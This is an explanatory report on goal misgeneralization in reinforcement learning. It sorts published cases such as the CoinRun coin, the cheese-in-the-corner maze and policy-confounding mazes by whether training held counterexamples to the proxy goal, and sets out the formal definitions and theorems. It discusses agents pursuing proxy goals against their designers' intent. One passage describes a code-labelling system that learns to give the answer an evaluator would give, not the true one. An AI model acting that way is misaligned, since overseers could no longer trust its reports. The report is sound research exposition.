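# Goal misgeneralization cases sorted by whether training contained counterexamples

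## Goal misgeneralization and the question of counterexamples

Goal misgeneralization is a failure in which a trained machine-learning system keeps its skills in new situations but uses them to pursue a goal other than the one its designers rewarded. Researchers have studied it mostly in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. The reward in these cases is correct, and the system earns it reliably throughout training, so the failure appears only when conditions change.

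### Policies, rewards and levels

A reinforcement-learning program, usually called an agent, observes the current state of its environment at each step and picks an action. It picks according to its policy, which gives a probability for each available action in every state. A reward function assigns a number, the reward, to each step. The return is the discounted sum of these rewards over a whole run, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. Training adjusts the policy, typically by changing the weights of a neural network, to increase the average return.

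In one example, a mouse searches a maze for a piece of cheese. It earns a reward of 1 for reaching the cheese and nothing otherwise. The mouse could memorize the turns in a single maze, so researchers generate many mazes, called levels, with different walls. They train the mouse on levels from one distribution, then test it on levels from another, where the mazes differ in some way but the reward function is the same.

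Suppose the cheese is in the top right corner of every training maze. A mouse that has learned to find cheese and a mouse that has learned to go to the top right corner receive the same return, and they may behave identically until the cheese is placed somewhere else. "Go to the cheese" is the intended goal, the one that the training reward correctly expresses. "Go to the corner" is a proxy goal, another goal that leads to similar behaviour in most training situations. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained a mouse in this way, and it went to the corner even when the cheese was elsewhere.

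### Two definitions

Langosco and colleagues use the term goal misgeneralization when an agent gets low reward in a changed environment because it continues to act capably but appears to optimize a different reward from the one it trained on. To test whether an agent acts capably, they use a distinction between agents and devices from earlier work by Laurent Orseau and colleagues. For a trajectory τ, the record of one run, p_agt(τ) is the probability of τ under a policy that pursues some goal, averaged over a prior distribution of possible goals. p_dev(τ) is the probability of τ under a device, a policy with no goal behind it, averaged over a prior distribution of policies. A policy has misgeneralized its goal if its test reward is low and p_agt(τ) exceeds p_dev(τ) on average over its test runs. The same calculation gives a probability for each candidate goal, and therefore a best guess at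 which goal the agent is pursuing.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) proposes a definition that applies to any learning system, with or without reinforcement learning. Two settings of a network's parameters can both do well on the training data and still differ on the test data. Which one training produces depends on chance, such as the random starting values, and on inductive bias, the tendency of a network and its training method to settle on one solution among several that fit. The paper calls a system capable of a task if it would need only a little tuning to do the task well, compared with learning the task from scratch. It calls a system's behaviour consistent with the goal of doing a task if an observer can view that behaviour as doing the task well without any tuning. A system misgeneralizes its goal if, in the test setting, it has the capabilities that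 the intended goal requires, but its behaviour is consistent with some other goal and not with the intended one.

Langosco and colleagues require goal-directed behaviour with low reward, while Shah and colleagues also require that the system could have pursued the intended goal in the new setting. Suppose a mouse's network never learned to recognize cheese because going to the corner was always enough in training, and the mouse still runs straight to the corner when the cheese is elsewhere. This is goal misgeneralization as Langosco and colleagues define it. For Shah and colleagues, it depends on how much tuning the mouse would need before it went for the cheese. If it had to learn nearly from scratch, they would call the case a capability failure.

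In practice, the two definitions cover much the same cases. Shah and colleagues call their account of capability provisional, choose examples by criteria that require only that the model visibly retain some skills, and accept the earlier team's experiments as demonstrations of goal misgeneralization. Neither definition depends on finding a goal inside the network. Shah and colleagues state that a system need not have an internal representation of a goal or a "desire" to pursue one, so "the mouse pursues the corner" describes the mouse's behavior.

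### Capability failure and wrongly specified reward

An agent can also do badly in a new situation because of a capability failure, where it stops behaving competently and an observer can't infer a goal from its behaviour. Langosco and colleagues checked that their formal test can distinguish this from goal misgeneralization, using a small grid world in which every accessible square was a candidate goal and they could compute the probabilities explicitly. A robust policy reached the goal wherever it was. A second policy reliably walked to the square where the goal had been in training, even after the goal moved. A third had memorized a single route and moved at random once its starting point changed. For each of the first two policies, the test gave a probability of 0.9999 that the run came from an agent, compared with about 0.07 for the third.

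By this measure, a misgeneralizing agent looks just as purposeful as a successful one, and the two differ only in reward. The test is hard to apply much beyond the grid world. Its developers acknowledge that a useful prior over goals is generally hard to define and that the computation soon becomes intractable in larger environments. For their video-game experiments, they instead propose a goal that plausibly fits the agent's behavior, and they accept that other goals might fit too.

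The separation matters because an incompetent agent causes accidents, while Langosco and colleagues argue that an agent that capably pursues the wrong goal can use its skills to bring about arbitrarily bad states.

A misspecified reward is a different problem from goal misgeneralization. If a designer who wanted the mouse to find the cheese had rewarded it for touching the corner, a mouse that ran to the corner would have earned the reward as specified. Langosco and colleagues offer a quick test. A system with a misspecified reward behaves in an unintended way and scores highly, while a system that has misgeneralized its goal scores poorly on the reward it was trained on. Shah and colleagues distinguish the two by whether the feedback is correct. A misspecified reward gives incorrect feedback, while in goal misgeneralization the feedback is correct but underspecified, meaning that more than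 one goal is consistent with it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) allows that a single system can have both problems, when the designers specify the goal imperfectly and the system then generalizes badly from what they specified.

### Whether the goals ever came apart in training

"Correct but underspecified" covers two different situations, and the maze can show both. In Langosco and colleagues' experiment, the cheese was in the corner of every training maze. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) describes a maze in which the cheese is usually in the corner but occasionally elsewhere. Each maze with the cheese elsewhere is a counterexample, a training situation in which pursuing the proxy goal earns less of the true reward than pursuing the intended goal. For any known case of goal misgeneralization, one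 can ask whether training contained counterexamples or whether the two goals diverged only at test time.

If both goals led to the same behaviour throughout training, the reward gave no reason to prefer one over the other, and the mouse that goes to the corner did not ignore any evidence. More training on the same mazes adds no pressure towards the cheese, because both policies already get full reward there. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) describes this problem for machine learning in general, calling a training procedure underspecified if it can return many distinct models that perform equally well on new data of the same kind. Langosco and colleagues consider goal misgeneralization unavoidable in their maze if the learning algorithm's inductive biases do not match what the designer wants. They compare it with a known difficulty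 in inverse reinforcement learning, the task of inferring a reward function from observed behaviour, where the same behaviour can be optimal under two reward functions that would require different behaviour in some unobserved situation.

Only inductive bias can then explain which goal the agent learns, and accounts of it differ in how much they claim. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) says only that the agent generalizes according to its inductive biases. *CoinRun* (2023), a paper by the company Aligned AI and its collaborators on the video game of that name, says that the system selects the simplest goal compatible with the data. Langosco and colleagues are more careful. They expect proxies to be easier to learn than the intended goal, perhaps because they rely on simpler features or provide more frequent feedback along the way, but they do not claim to know in advance which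 proxy the agent will learn.

If the two goals did call for different behavior at times in training, the agent learned the proxy despite some evidence against it, and that needs a different explanation. The most likely one is that there was little of that evidence. Suppose the cheese lies away from the corner in one maze out of a hundred, the corner mouse always misses it there, and returns aren't discounted. The corner mouse then averages a return of 0.99 and the cheese mouse 1.00. Training never finds exactly the best policy, and it can easily end with one that falls short by 0.01. Abdel Sadek and colleagues argue more generally that when the situations that separate the goals are rare, a policy with the wrong goal is approximately optimal.

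Still, a training method that optimizes harder, or that seeks out the mazes where the mouse does badly, can in principle close a gap of a hundredth. With no counterexamples the gap is zero, so there is nothing for such a method to correct. The remedy proposed by Abdel Sadek and colleagues assumes that one can train on the separating situations after identifying them. They acknowledge that if none is accessible before deployment, the problem may call for different assumptions.

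A similar problem arises in image classification. In *Diversify and Disambiguate*, Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) describe a hypothetical training set where cows appear only on grass and camels only on sand, so a classifier can label every training image correctly from the background alone. They consider this complete correlation a harder problem than imperfect correlation, where the background usually matches the label but a classifier that relies on it gets some training images wrong.

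### The distinction in the original papers

Langosco and colleagues' general conditions for goal misgeneralization are training diverse enough to produce robust skills, and a proxy that correlates with the intended goal in training but diverges from it at test time. These conditions leave open whether training contains counterexamples, since a proxy can correlate with a goal without always coinciding with it. They sort their own experiments by the kind of proxy: a direction, a location, an ambiguous visual cue, or a goal that is useful only as a means.

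Langosco and colleagues mention the other distinction in passing. When they introduce Keys and Chests, a maze in which the agent needs keys to open chests and is rewarded only for opening chests, they note that the proxy in their earlier experiments was perfectly correlated with the intended goal. They call the new environment "a different type of example". They also report that the mouse kept heading for the corner in mazes where the corner was an imperfect proxy. They describe this result as somewhat surprising, which suggests that they expected counterexamples to make a difference.

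In Shah and colleagues' Monster Gridworld, an agent collects apples for reward and picks up shields against monsters, and it learns to value shields too much. They note that the information needed to tell this goal from the intended one "is present during training", since the agent earns reward for apples and never for shields. An agent with the wrong goal would still perform well in training, which they consider enough to make goal misgeneralization possible. It is less clear whether this information amounts to a counterexample, because an agent can have evidence about what earns reward without ever losing reward by following the proxy. Settling the question requires a formal test, such as the one Abdel Sadek and colleagues apply to individual levels.

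Most introductions to the subject skip all this because they use the standard example, in which the proxy never failed in training. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on levels of the game CoinRun where the coin was always at the far right end, and the agent then ran past coins they had placed elsewhere. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to explain goal misgeneralization to policymakers, next to an example of a misspecified goal. A reader who knows only the coin example could easily assume that goal misgeneralization requires training without counterexamples, but neither of the 2022 definitions includes that condition.

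The retellings also differ on what the agent learned. Bengio and colleagues write that it went to the coin's original location. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* describes the learned goal as reaching the end of the level, and *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* says the agent just moves to the right. These all amounted to the same behavior on the training levels. But a counterexample is always to a particular proxy, so whether training contained one depends on which proxy is meant.

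## What counts as a counterexample

A maze is easy to recognize as a counterexample when the cheese lies across the maze from the corner, because a mouse that goes to the corner misses the cheese. Mazes are harder to judge when the mouse can't reach the cheese or has to cross it to get to the corner. Abdel Sadek and colleagues settle such cases with a formal test for individual levels.

### Distinguishing and non-distinguishing levels

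Let V(π, θ) be the average return that policy π earns in level θ under the intended goal, and let Ṽ(π, θ) be the average return it would earn if the reward were for the proxy goal. A goal often has more than one best policy in a level, for example when two routes are equally short, so let Π\*(θ) be the set of policies with the highest V and Π̃\*(θ) the set with the highest Ṽ.

A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for the proxy goal is also best for the intended goal:

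Π̃\*(θ) ⊆ Π\*(θ)

A level is C-distinguishing, for some constant C ≥ 0, if at least one policy that is best for the proxy goal falls short on the intended goal by more than C:

V(π, θ) < max V(π′, θ) − C, for some π in Π̃\*(θ)

With C = 0, every level belongs to one class or the other. A larger C leaves some levels unclassified because following the proxy there can reduce reward, but never by more than C. The constant also fills a gap in the earlier work. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that Langosco and colleagues formally define goal-directed behaviour but not low reward.

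### Why the definition is asymmetric

A level counts as non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for the proxy goal also earns the full true reward. The reverse is not required, so a policy that is best for the intended goal can do badly on the proxy. Abdel Sadek and colleagues chose this definition because they want to know whether training in a level discourages an agent from pursuing the proxy. Training in such a level gives the agent no reason to abandon any policy that is best for the proxy.

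A level can be non-distinguishing even when the cheese is far from the corner. If walls block the mouse from the cheese but not from the corner, every policy earns a true reward of zero, so the policy that runs to the corner is as good for the intended goal as any other. If walls instead block the corner but not the cheese, the level is distinguishing, because every policy ties at zero on the proxy goal, including those that ignore the cheese and lose the true reward.

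If the cheese lies on the only path to the corner, whether the level is distinguishing depends on whether the run continues after the mouse eats the cheese. If it does, the level is non-distinguishing, because a mouse that takes a shortest path to the corner must cross the cheese and reaches it as early as any mouse could. In the maze that Abdel Sadek and colleagues built, however, the run ends when the mouse eats the cheese. The mouse can then never reach the corner, so every policy scores zero on the proxy. This makes the level distinguishing, because standing still does as well on the proxy as any other policy but never gets the cheese.

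The full name for these levels is "possibly distinguishing", because a level qualifies if at least one of the policies that are best for the proxy loses reward under the true goal. Suppose a maze has two equally short routes to the corner, one of them through the cheese, and play continues after the mouse reaches the cheese. The level is distinguishing because the other route misses the cheese. But a mouse that happens to prefer the route through the cheese loses no reward, so training in that level doesn't correct it.

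The definition also compares the goals only at their best policies. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* describes a broader notion from research on misspecified rewards, which Skalse and colleagues introduced in 2022. A reward and its proxy are hackable if, for some pair of policies, the one that scores strictly higher on the proxy scores strictly lower on the true reward. Suppose two mice are in the maze where the cheese is on the only path to the corner and play continues after the cheese is eaten. One runs straight to the cheese and stops. The other dawdles, eats late and carries on to the corner. The dawdler scores higher on the proxy and lower on the true reward, so the goals are hackable in this level. The level is still non-distinguishing, because the dawdler's policy isn't the best for the proxy either. The two goals can therefore push a half-trained mouse in different directions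 even in a non-distinguishing level.

### From training to deployment

Abdel Sadek and colleagues model training and deployment as different mixes of C-distinguishing and non-distinguishing levels. C-distinguishing levels have probability α in training and a larger probability β in deployment, so that 0 ≤ α < β ≤ 1. They are mainly interested in α close to zero and β close to one, where the agent rarely meets a conflict between the goals in training and almost always meets one in deployment.

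They also assume that the reward is reliable in distinguishing levels, but acknowledge that this may fail in practice because a designer is more likely to get the reward wrong in a rare corner case. If the reward is wrong in a level where the goals conflict, that level may not count against the proxy.

Their first theorem concerns ordinary training, which aims for the highest average return over a fixed distribution of levels. Returns run from 0 to 1. Since training is never exact, they model it as finding some policy whose average return is within a small margin ε of the best. They prove that if α ≤ ε, at least one such policy is optimal for the proxy goal in deployment and falls short of the best true return there by more than βC.

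The proof constructs such a policy. In each C-distinguishing level, it uses a policy that is best for the proxy and loses more than C. In every other level, it uses any policy that is best for the proxy. These combine into a single policy because the agent can observe which level it is in. In training, the combined policy loses nothing on the non-distinguishing levels, by definition, and at most 1 on the others, because returns can't differ by more than that. Its average training loss is therefore at most α, which is within the margin. In deployment, it loses more than C on a share β of the levels, and more than βC on average.

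Suppose that 1% of training levels are distinguishing, and that a corner mouse loses 0.8 in each of them. Its training shortfall is

0.01 × 0.8 + 0.99 × 0 = 0.008

If all deployment levels are distinguishing, its shortfall there is 0.8, a hundred times larger. If half are, the shortfall is 0.4. The theorem requires a margin of 0.01 because it allows for a loss of up to 1 in each distinguishing level, but in this example a margin of 0.008 is enough.

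A shortfall of 0.008 is easy to overlook. If the discount factor is 0.99 and the cheese is ten steps away, a mouse that goes straight there earns 0.99⁹, or about 0.914, while a mouse that wastes one step earns about 0.904. If every maze were like this, a mouse that always went for the cheese but wasted one step each time would lose about 0.009 on average. That is slightly more than the 0.008 lost by a corner mouse that never took a wrong turn, so the corner mouse would have the higher average training return.

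If training contains no distinguishing levels, the shortfall is zero. The condition α ≤ ε then holds even for ε = 0, so the theorem also covers perfect optimization.

At α = 0.01, perfect optimization would rule out the corner mouse, but it wouldn't guarantee the right goal in every maze. A policy in this framework can respond to each level separately, so it could go to the cheese in every maze that occurs in training and to the corner in a maze that doesn't. Whether a network also goes to the cheese in new mazes depends on its inductive bias, which the theorem doesn't cover.

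For the same reason, the theorem shows that goal misgeneralization is possible but not how likely it is, as Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge. Some policies within the margin do seek the cheese, and the theorem doesn't establish which kind training will produce. A share above the margin doesn't guarantee safety either. If the proxy falls short by only 0.05 in each distinguishing level, then even with α = 0.1 the overall shortfall is 0.005, still within a margin of 0.01.

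Determining likelihood requires experiments, including those in which Abdel Sadek and colleagues vary α. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats it as a problem of predicting, from how an agent was trained, how it will behave in environments unlike those it trained on. The study covers more than 100 training pipelines and evaluates each on more than 250 such environments. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove that a different training objective, based on worst-case regret, would exclude the policy described in their first theorem.

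### Differences in reward, in return and in experience

Saying that training contained a counterexample can mean at least three things. The loosest meaning is that the two goals would produce different rewards at some moment. In the maze where the mouse crosses the cheese and continues to the corner, it receives reward at the cheese and none at the corner, so anyone reading a log of the rewards could see which goal was rewarded. But a mouse that seeks the corner still receives the full return, so training puts no pressure on it to change. The apples and shields in Shah and colleagues' Monster Gridworld provide at least this kind of counterexample.

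Counting every momentary difference in reward as a counterexample is too loose for sorting cases, because almost any two goals would give different rewards at some moment in a varied environment. Such differences might still matter for a system that learned to predict which events produce reward, but a method that only compares total returns could not use them.

In a stricter sense, a counterexample is a training level where pursuing the proxy lowers return. Distinguishing levels fit this definition, except that some policies may pursue the proxy in them without losing return. This report sorts the known cases by α, the share of training levels that are distinguishing.

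In the strictest sense, training contained a counterexample only if the agent encountered the conflict. A level can have positive probability and never come up. If one level in 10,000 is distinguishing and training draws 10,000 levels independently, the chance of drawing none is about 37%. Even when such a level comes up, the agent may not learn from it. A mouse that has learned to run to the corner finds nothing there, then runs to the corner again on its next attempt. Unless it happens to reach the cheese on one of its attempts, every attempt scores zero, and the training method has no better attempt to reinforce.

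### Policy confounding

An agent's own behaviour can also stop it from encountering the relevant situations. *Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023) studies this under the name policy confounding. A trained agent follows much the same path every time, and two things may always occur together along that path even though the environment does not link them. The agent can then rely on one as a sign of the other.

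The main example is a maze with a green target and a purple target. The agent sees a green or purple signal only at the start and has to remember it, but it always observes its location. It earns 1 for reaching the target of the signalled colour, loses 1 for reaching the other, and loses 0.1 for each step. Once the agent has learned the best routes, it goes up after a green signal and down after a purple one. It then no longer needs to remember the signal, because being on the upper path means that the signal was green.

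Suau and colleagues trained agents in this maze and tested them in a version with a patch of ice that pushes an agent from one path to the other. An agent that sees green and goes up can slide down onto the path it associates with purple. Returns fell in the icy version, and Suau and colleagues conclude that the agents could no longer choose the correct target after sliding. The ice only forces agents onto routes they could have taken in the original maze.

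Their formal definition compares two quantities. Let Φ(s) be the part of state s that the agent's network keeps, such as its location. The policy π confounds this representation if, for some state and action a,

R^π(Φ(s), a) ≠ R^π(do(Φ(s)), a)

or if the same inequality holds for the probabilities of what happens next. The left side is the reward that follows in the states the agent visits under its own policy. On the right, the "do" operator, which comes from the study of causal inference, sets the location by intervention and considers every state that shares it, visited or not. In the maze, arriving at the green target always pays 1 under the best policy. For an agent placed there by intervention, it may pay 1 or −1, depending on the signal.

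The training curves suggest that the agents lost a skill. Suau and colleagues used PPO, a common algorithm that learns only from runs of its current policy, in this maze and two other small grid worlds. In all three, performance on the altered test version first rose along with training performance, then fell once the agent had settled on a route. DQN, which also learns from stored runs of earlier policies, performed optimally in both versions long after it had found the best route.

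PPO and DQN differ in many ways, so comparing them can't isolate the cause. A better comparison is between DQN agents with different memory sizes. DQN maintained its performance in the icy maze when it stored 100,000 experiences, but did worse when it stored only the latest 10,000. The small-memory agent coped better with unfamiliar routes when it took a random action 10% of the time. The environment and reward stayed the same throughout, while the agent's data differed in whether it still included runs off its usual path. Suau and colleagues leave open how far this happens in more realistic settings.

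In another of their environments, an agent must collect a key near one end of a corridor and open a door at the other end. During training, the agent always starts near the key, so it has the key by the time it approaches the door. When it starts near the door instead, it heads for the door without the key. Random noise was not enough to prevent this failure.

Suau's *Breaking Habits* (2025) returns to this example and traces part of the problem to how training weights the agent's experiences. Many algorithms update an agent using the advantage of an action, which is its estimated return minus the average return expected from that state. Suau shows that the advantage contains a factor 1 − P, where P is the probability of a state-action combination among all those the network treats as the same state. This factor gives more weight to rare departures from habit. A combination that occurs 99%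 of the time gets a factor of 0.01, and one that occurs 1% of the time gets 0.99. In three simple environments, agents trained with advantages coped with unfamiliar routes, and agents trained with raw estimates of return did not. But PPO normally uses advantages too, so using them can't be enough to prevent the problem. Suau reports that batch size and how an implementation rescales advantages also make a large difference.

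These agents are hard to sort by level. One could describe the habit in the coloured maze as a proxy goal, "go to the target on whichever path you are on". An agent that saw green and went down to the purple target would satisfy this goal but lose true reward, so the original maze is already a distinguishing level for it. The trained agent never loses reward this way because it always starts on the correct path. A count of levels would therefore show plenty of evidence against the proxy, even though the agent no longer encounters any.

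It is also debatable whether the habit is a goal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues distinguish goal misgeneralization, where the shortcut is a different reward function, from shortcuts in a policy, and cite the work on policy confounding for the latter. Suau and colleagues instead contrast their own experiments, in which the agent helps to create the misleading correlation, with those of Langosco and colleagues, in which the designers built it into the training levels.

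### A counterexample to which proxy?

All these definitions apply to a pair of goals in an environment, so the same training levels can contain many counterexamples to one proxy and none to another. For example, an agent might start at the left wall of an open room on a grid, with a coin against the right wall in the same row. There are ten levels, one for each row.

If the proxy is "move right until you reach the wall", the quickest route goes straight across and ends at the coin. All ten levels are non-distinguishing, so α = 0. If the proxy is instead "go to the lower right corner", the agent can take its steps right and down in any order, and all but one of the quickest routes miss the coin. Only the level along the bottom row is non-distinguishing, so α = 0.9.

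Moving the coin up and down the wall in this way produces nine counterexamples to the corner proxy and none to the moving-right proxy, but only if the agent's starting row moves with the coin. If the agent always started in the same row, running straight across would usually miss the coin, and those levels would be counterexamples to both proxies.

The disagreement over what the CoinRun agent learned matters because a change to the training levels could provide counterexamples to one suggested proxy but not to another.

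Training always leaves some proxy without counterexamples. If no training level has a green sky, then "collect the coin unless the sky is green" has none, however varied the levels are in other respects. A claim that training contained no counterexamples therefore means little until someone names the proxy, and usually people can name it only after seeing what the agent does at test time. So Abdel Sadek and colleagues don't assume that a designer knows the proxy in advance.

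### Goal-environment ambiguity

In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) give a separate definition of training that can't distinguish between two goals. They ask how to train an AI system to report its beliefs honestly, including beliefs about things its developers can't check. They model the environment as a graph of causes and effects that includes the system's decisions and a utility, the quantity that training rewards. Developers can train the system only under a limited set S of conditions, such as different probabilities for the variables in the graph.

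Training is ambiguous between the intended utility U and another utility Ũ if the two have the same set of best policies under every condition σ in S:

Π̃\*(σ) = Π\*(σ)

Ambiguous training, as Friedl and colleagues define it, resembles a training distribution with α = 0, but it requires the two sets of best policies to be equal, where Abdel Sadek and colleagues require only that one contain the other. The two definitions give different results for the maze with the cheese on the only path to the corner, provided that play continues after the mouse eats. Every best policy for the corner is also best for the cheese, so the level is non-distinguishing. But a mouse that eats the cheese and stops is best for the cheese and fails to reach the corner. The sets are therefore unequal, and the training is unambiguous by Friedl and colleagues' definition, even though it gives a mouse that seeks the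 corner no reason to change.

Friedl and colleagues' main result on goal misgeneralization does not need the stricter condition. It assumes that a training method may produce any system that behaves optimally under the training conditions. If training is ambiguous between U and Ũ, and the best policies for Ũ do very badly on U under some new condition, then the method may produce a system that pursues Ũ there. The proof takes a system that is optimal for Ũ under all conditions and shows that it is also optimal for U in training. This step uses only the one-way inclusion, so the argument would also work for the mouse. Like the theorem on rare distinguishing levels, the result shows that misgeneralization is possible without giving its probability.

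Their definition of goal misgeneralization is also narrower than the two from 2022, because it requires the system to be exactly optimal under every training condition. The corner mouse that misses the cheese in one maze out of a hundred falls short by 0.008, so it would not qualify. The definition therefore excludes many of the cases where training contained counterexamples, because the system lost some return in training by following a proxy.

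Friedl and colleagues apply their result to a system that answers questions and earns reward when an evaluator judges the answer correct. One of their examples is a system that labels code as correct or faulty. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training, "give the true answer" and "give the answer the evaluator would give" earn the same reward, and training may produce a system that does either. The two behaviors lead to different answers when the code has a flaw too subtle for the evaluator to find.

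Including such code in training would not help if the same evaluator judged the answers. The two goals would then lead to different answers during training, but the reward would favour agreeing with the evaluator. Friedl and colleagues prove, under some technical conditions, that if the system can learn to predict the evaluator's mistakes, every system that is optimal in training will imitate the evaluator. The assumption of a reliable reward is false here, so the difficult code becomes evidence against the intended goal.

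## Cases without counterexamples where a place stands in for an object

If the rewarded object stays in one place throughout training, that place predicts the reward as well as the object does. Moving the object at test time shows whether the agent goes to the object or the place. The game CoinRun, the maze with the cheese in the corner and the small grid world DistShift all have this design.

### The coin at the end of the level

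*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2019) introduced CoinRun, a platform game, to measure how well agents handle levels they haven't seen. The agent controls a character that starts at the far left of each level. A single coin lies at the far right, with fixed and moving obstacles in between. The coin is the only source of reward. A level ends when the character takes the coin or hits an obstacle, or after 1,000 steps.

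The coin's position was therefore part of the original game and wasn't chosen to mislead an agent about its goal. Cobbe and colleagues tested whether agents overfit, meaning that they do worse on new levels than on their training levels. Agents overfitted substantially when trained on fewer than 4,000 levels. But the test levels came from the same generator, so the coin was at the far right there too. An agent that just ran right could score as well as one that looked for coins. Cobbe and colleagues also built a harder variant, CoinRun-Platforms, with several coins scattered at random. Running right isn't enough in that variant, because the agent sometimes has to retrace its steps.

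Langosco and colleagues trained agents with PPO on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps, with the coin in its usual position and a reward of 10 for reaching it. In the test levels, they put the coin in a random place that the agent could reach. The agents still got past enemies and obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level. Agents trained from different random starting values behaved the same way.

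Stuart Armstrong and colleagues repeated the experiment in their paper *CoinRun* and wrote the two goals as reward functions. One gives 1 when the agent first gets the coin, and the other gives 1 when it first reaches the right end. These functions are identical on the training levels, so every policy, good or bad, gets the same return under both, and the reward could not favour the coin even early in training. This is a stronger condition than α = 0, which concerns only the policies that are best for the proxy.

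### Coins taken in passing

An agent that runs to the right will hit some coins because they are in its way. The standard agent that Armstrong and colleagues trained took the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels. To judge whether this reflects partial success or pursuit of the wrong goal, one needs to know how many coins an agent would take if it ignored them.

The most direct control is to make the coin invisible. The agent keeps its skill at jumping and dodging, so any difference in the number of coins it takes must come from seeing them. Shah and colleagues ran this control in their own replication, which used a different algorithm, V-MPO, and a network with memory. They trained ten agents from different random seeds on up to 100 million possible levels and tested each agent for 1,000 episodes. The agents trained with the coin at the end earned nearly identical rewards whether or not the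 coin was visible, which suggests that they took coins only by accident.

Langosco and colleagues also estimated how often an agent would pick up an invisible coin. Their agents missed the visible coin somewhat less often than this estimate implied, even when the coin was at the end of every training level. The coin may therefore have influenced them slightly. The two studies used different algorithms, networks and numbers of levels, so it is hard to say why one found a small effect and the other almost none.

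Armstrong and colleagues used a different baseline, a scripted player that switches at random between moving right, jumping right and moving right and down. It took the coin in 55.50% of levels, 3.63 percentage points less than the trained agent. With 50,000 levels, the standard error of each percentage is about 0.2 points, so chance in the selection of levels can't plausibly explain the gap. But the trained agent avoids monsters and lava that the scripted player runs into, so it survives longer and passes more coins. Armstrong and colleagues consider this a plausible explanation for the whole gap. Because the two players differ in skill as well as in training, the comparison can't rule out that the trained agent is slightly attracted to the coin.

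They therefore also watched what the agent did. In one level it jumped against the right-hand wall indefinitely with the coin visible behind it, so any attraction to the coin was too weak to turn it around. In another it stayed back from monsters near the coin, although it could have jumped to the coin and collected the reward before they came close.

Whether 59.13% is low enough to count as misgeneralization depends on the comparison. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* notes that neither Shah and colleagues nor Langosco and colleagues set a formal reference value for poor performance. The trained agent does only slightly better than a player that ignores the coin. It also falls well short of what is possible, because an agent that Armstrong and colleagues retrained with their proposed remedy took 71.70% of the coins.

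The agent learned to go back for coins after only 100,000 steps of retraining, compared with 200 million steps in the original run, so it probably already had most of the skills it needed. This matters because Shah and colleagues count a system as misgeneralizing only if it is capable of the intended goal.

The controls also suggest that "keep moving right" describes the proxy better than the usual "reach the end of the level". Taking the coin ends the level, so an agent that did everything it could to reach the far end would jump over any coin in its path. It would take fewer visible coins than invisible ones, but Shah and colleagues found no such difference. The agent never met a coin halfway along a level in training, so it had no way to learn that one would stop it.

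### What the agent's two networks learned

Langosco and colleagues investigated the proxy further by examining the two parts of a PPO agent separately. The actor is the policy, which chooses the actions. The critic estimates the return the agent can expect from the current screen, and training uses these estimates to judge whether an action turned out better or worse than expected. After training, only the actor determines what the agent does. In their agents, the actor and critic shared the layers that process the image and had separate layers above those.

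The critic's estimates depend on how close the agent is to the end of the level. The discount factor in the experiment was 0.999, so a 10-point coin is worth about 6.1 points from 500 steps away and 9.5 from 50 steps away, ignoring the risk of dying first. Cobbe and colleagues report that an optimal agent needs 50 to 500 steps to finish a level. To make good estimates, the critic had to learn some visible sign that the end was near. On the training levels, the coin and the wall behind it were equally good signs.

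To find out which sign the critic used, Langosco and colleagues compared its estimates on 950 images from different stages of levels, some with a visible coin and some without. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. They also mapped how strongly each pixel influenced the estimate, and the end wall stood out at least as much as the coin, although they caution that the maps alone don't rule out some influence from the coin.

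An agent that runs to a solid wall and stays there could be seeking the wall or trying to keep moving right. Langosco and colleagues distinguished these possibilities by making the end wall permeable. The agent reached the wall in 114 runs and passed through it every time. The critic's estimate was highest when the agent was just left of the wall, where the coin usually was in training. If the actor had followed the critic's estimates, it would have stopped at the wall or gone back to it.

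The actor had therefore learned the proxy "move right" and the critic the proxy "be at the end wall", both of which fit the same training data. Langosco and colleagues conclude that the two have different inductive biases, and call the actor's goal "a non-robust proxy of a non-robust proxy". They add that an actor could misgeneralize this way even if the critic had learned to value the right thing.

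The actor and critic probably differ because they have to produce different outputs. The critic has to produce a number that changes as the agent gets closer to the end, which requires some cue from the image. The actor has to choose a button, and buttons that move the character right were nearly always correct. In an earlier post on the project from 2021, Koch, Langosco and colleagues call "move right" an action space proxy, a rule that is simple in terms of the agent's actions but does not correspond to any simple feature of what it sees.

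The critic's proxy is a goal only in a loose sense, because the critic never acts. In training, every screen that showed the end of a level before the agent had taken the coin also contained a coin, so a high estimate for such a screen without a coin is a wrong prediction about an unfamiliar screen. Still, the result complicates Armstrong and colleagues' claim that an AI selects the simplest goal compatible with its data. The simplest goal apparently differed between the critic and the actor, so predicting the learned goal from simplicity requires an account of what is simple for the particular network.

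The two proxies would also need different counterexamples. If there were additional tall walls on the way to the coin, an agent that stops at the first wall would miss the reward, but one that climbs them and keeps moving right would still get it.

### The cheese in the corner

CoinRun already places its coin at the end of each level, but Langosco and colleagues had to create the correlation between object and place for their maze experiment. The original game, Maze, comes from the same suite as their version of CoinRun and puts the cheese in a random place. They fixed the cheese in the upper right corner during training and placed it randomly again for the test.

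A fixed preference for certain buttons could explain the agent's behavior in CoinRun, but it can't explain how the mouse reaches the corner of a new maze. Running right in CoinRun takes skill at jumping and dodging, but the direction hardly ever changes. The way to the upper right corner is different in every maze and often leads left or down for a while, so the mouse must adapt its route to the walls. Koch and colleagues originally classed the maze with CoinRun as an action space proxy. The 2022 paper lists it as a location proxy, which seems a better description.

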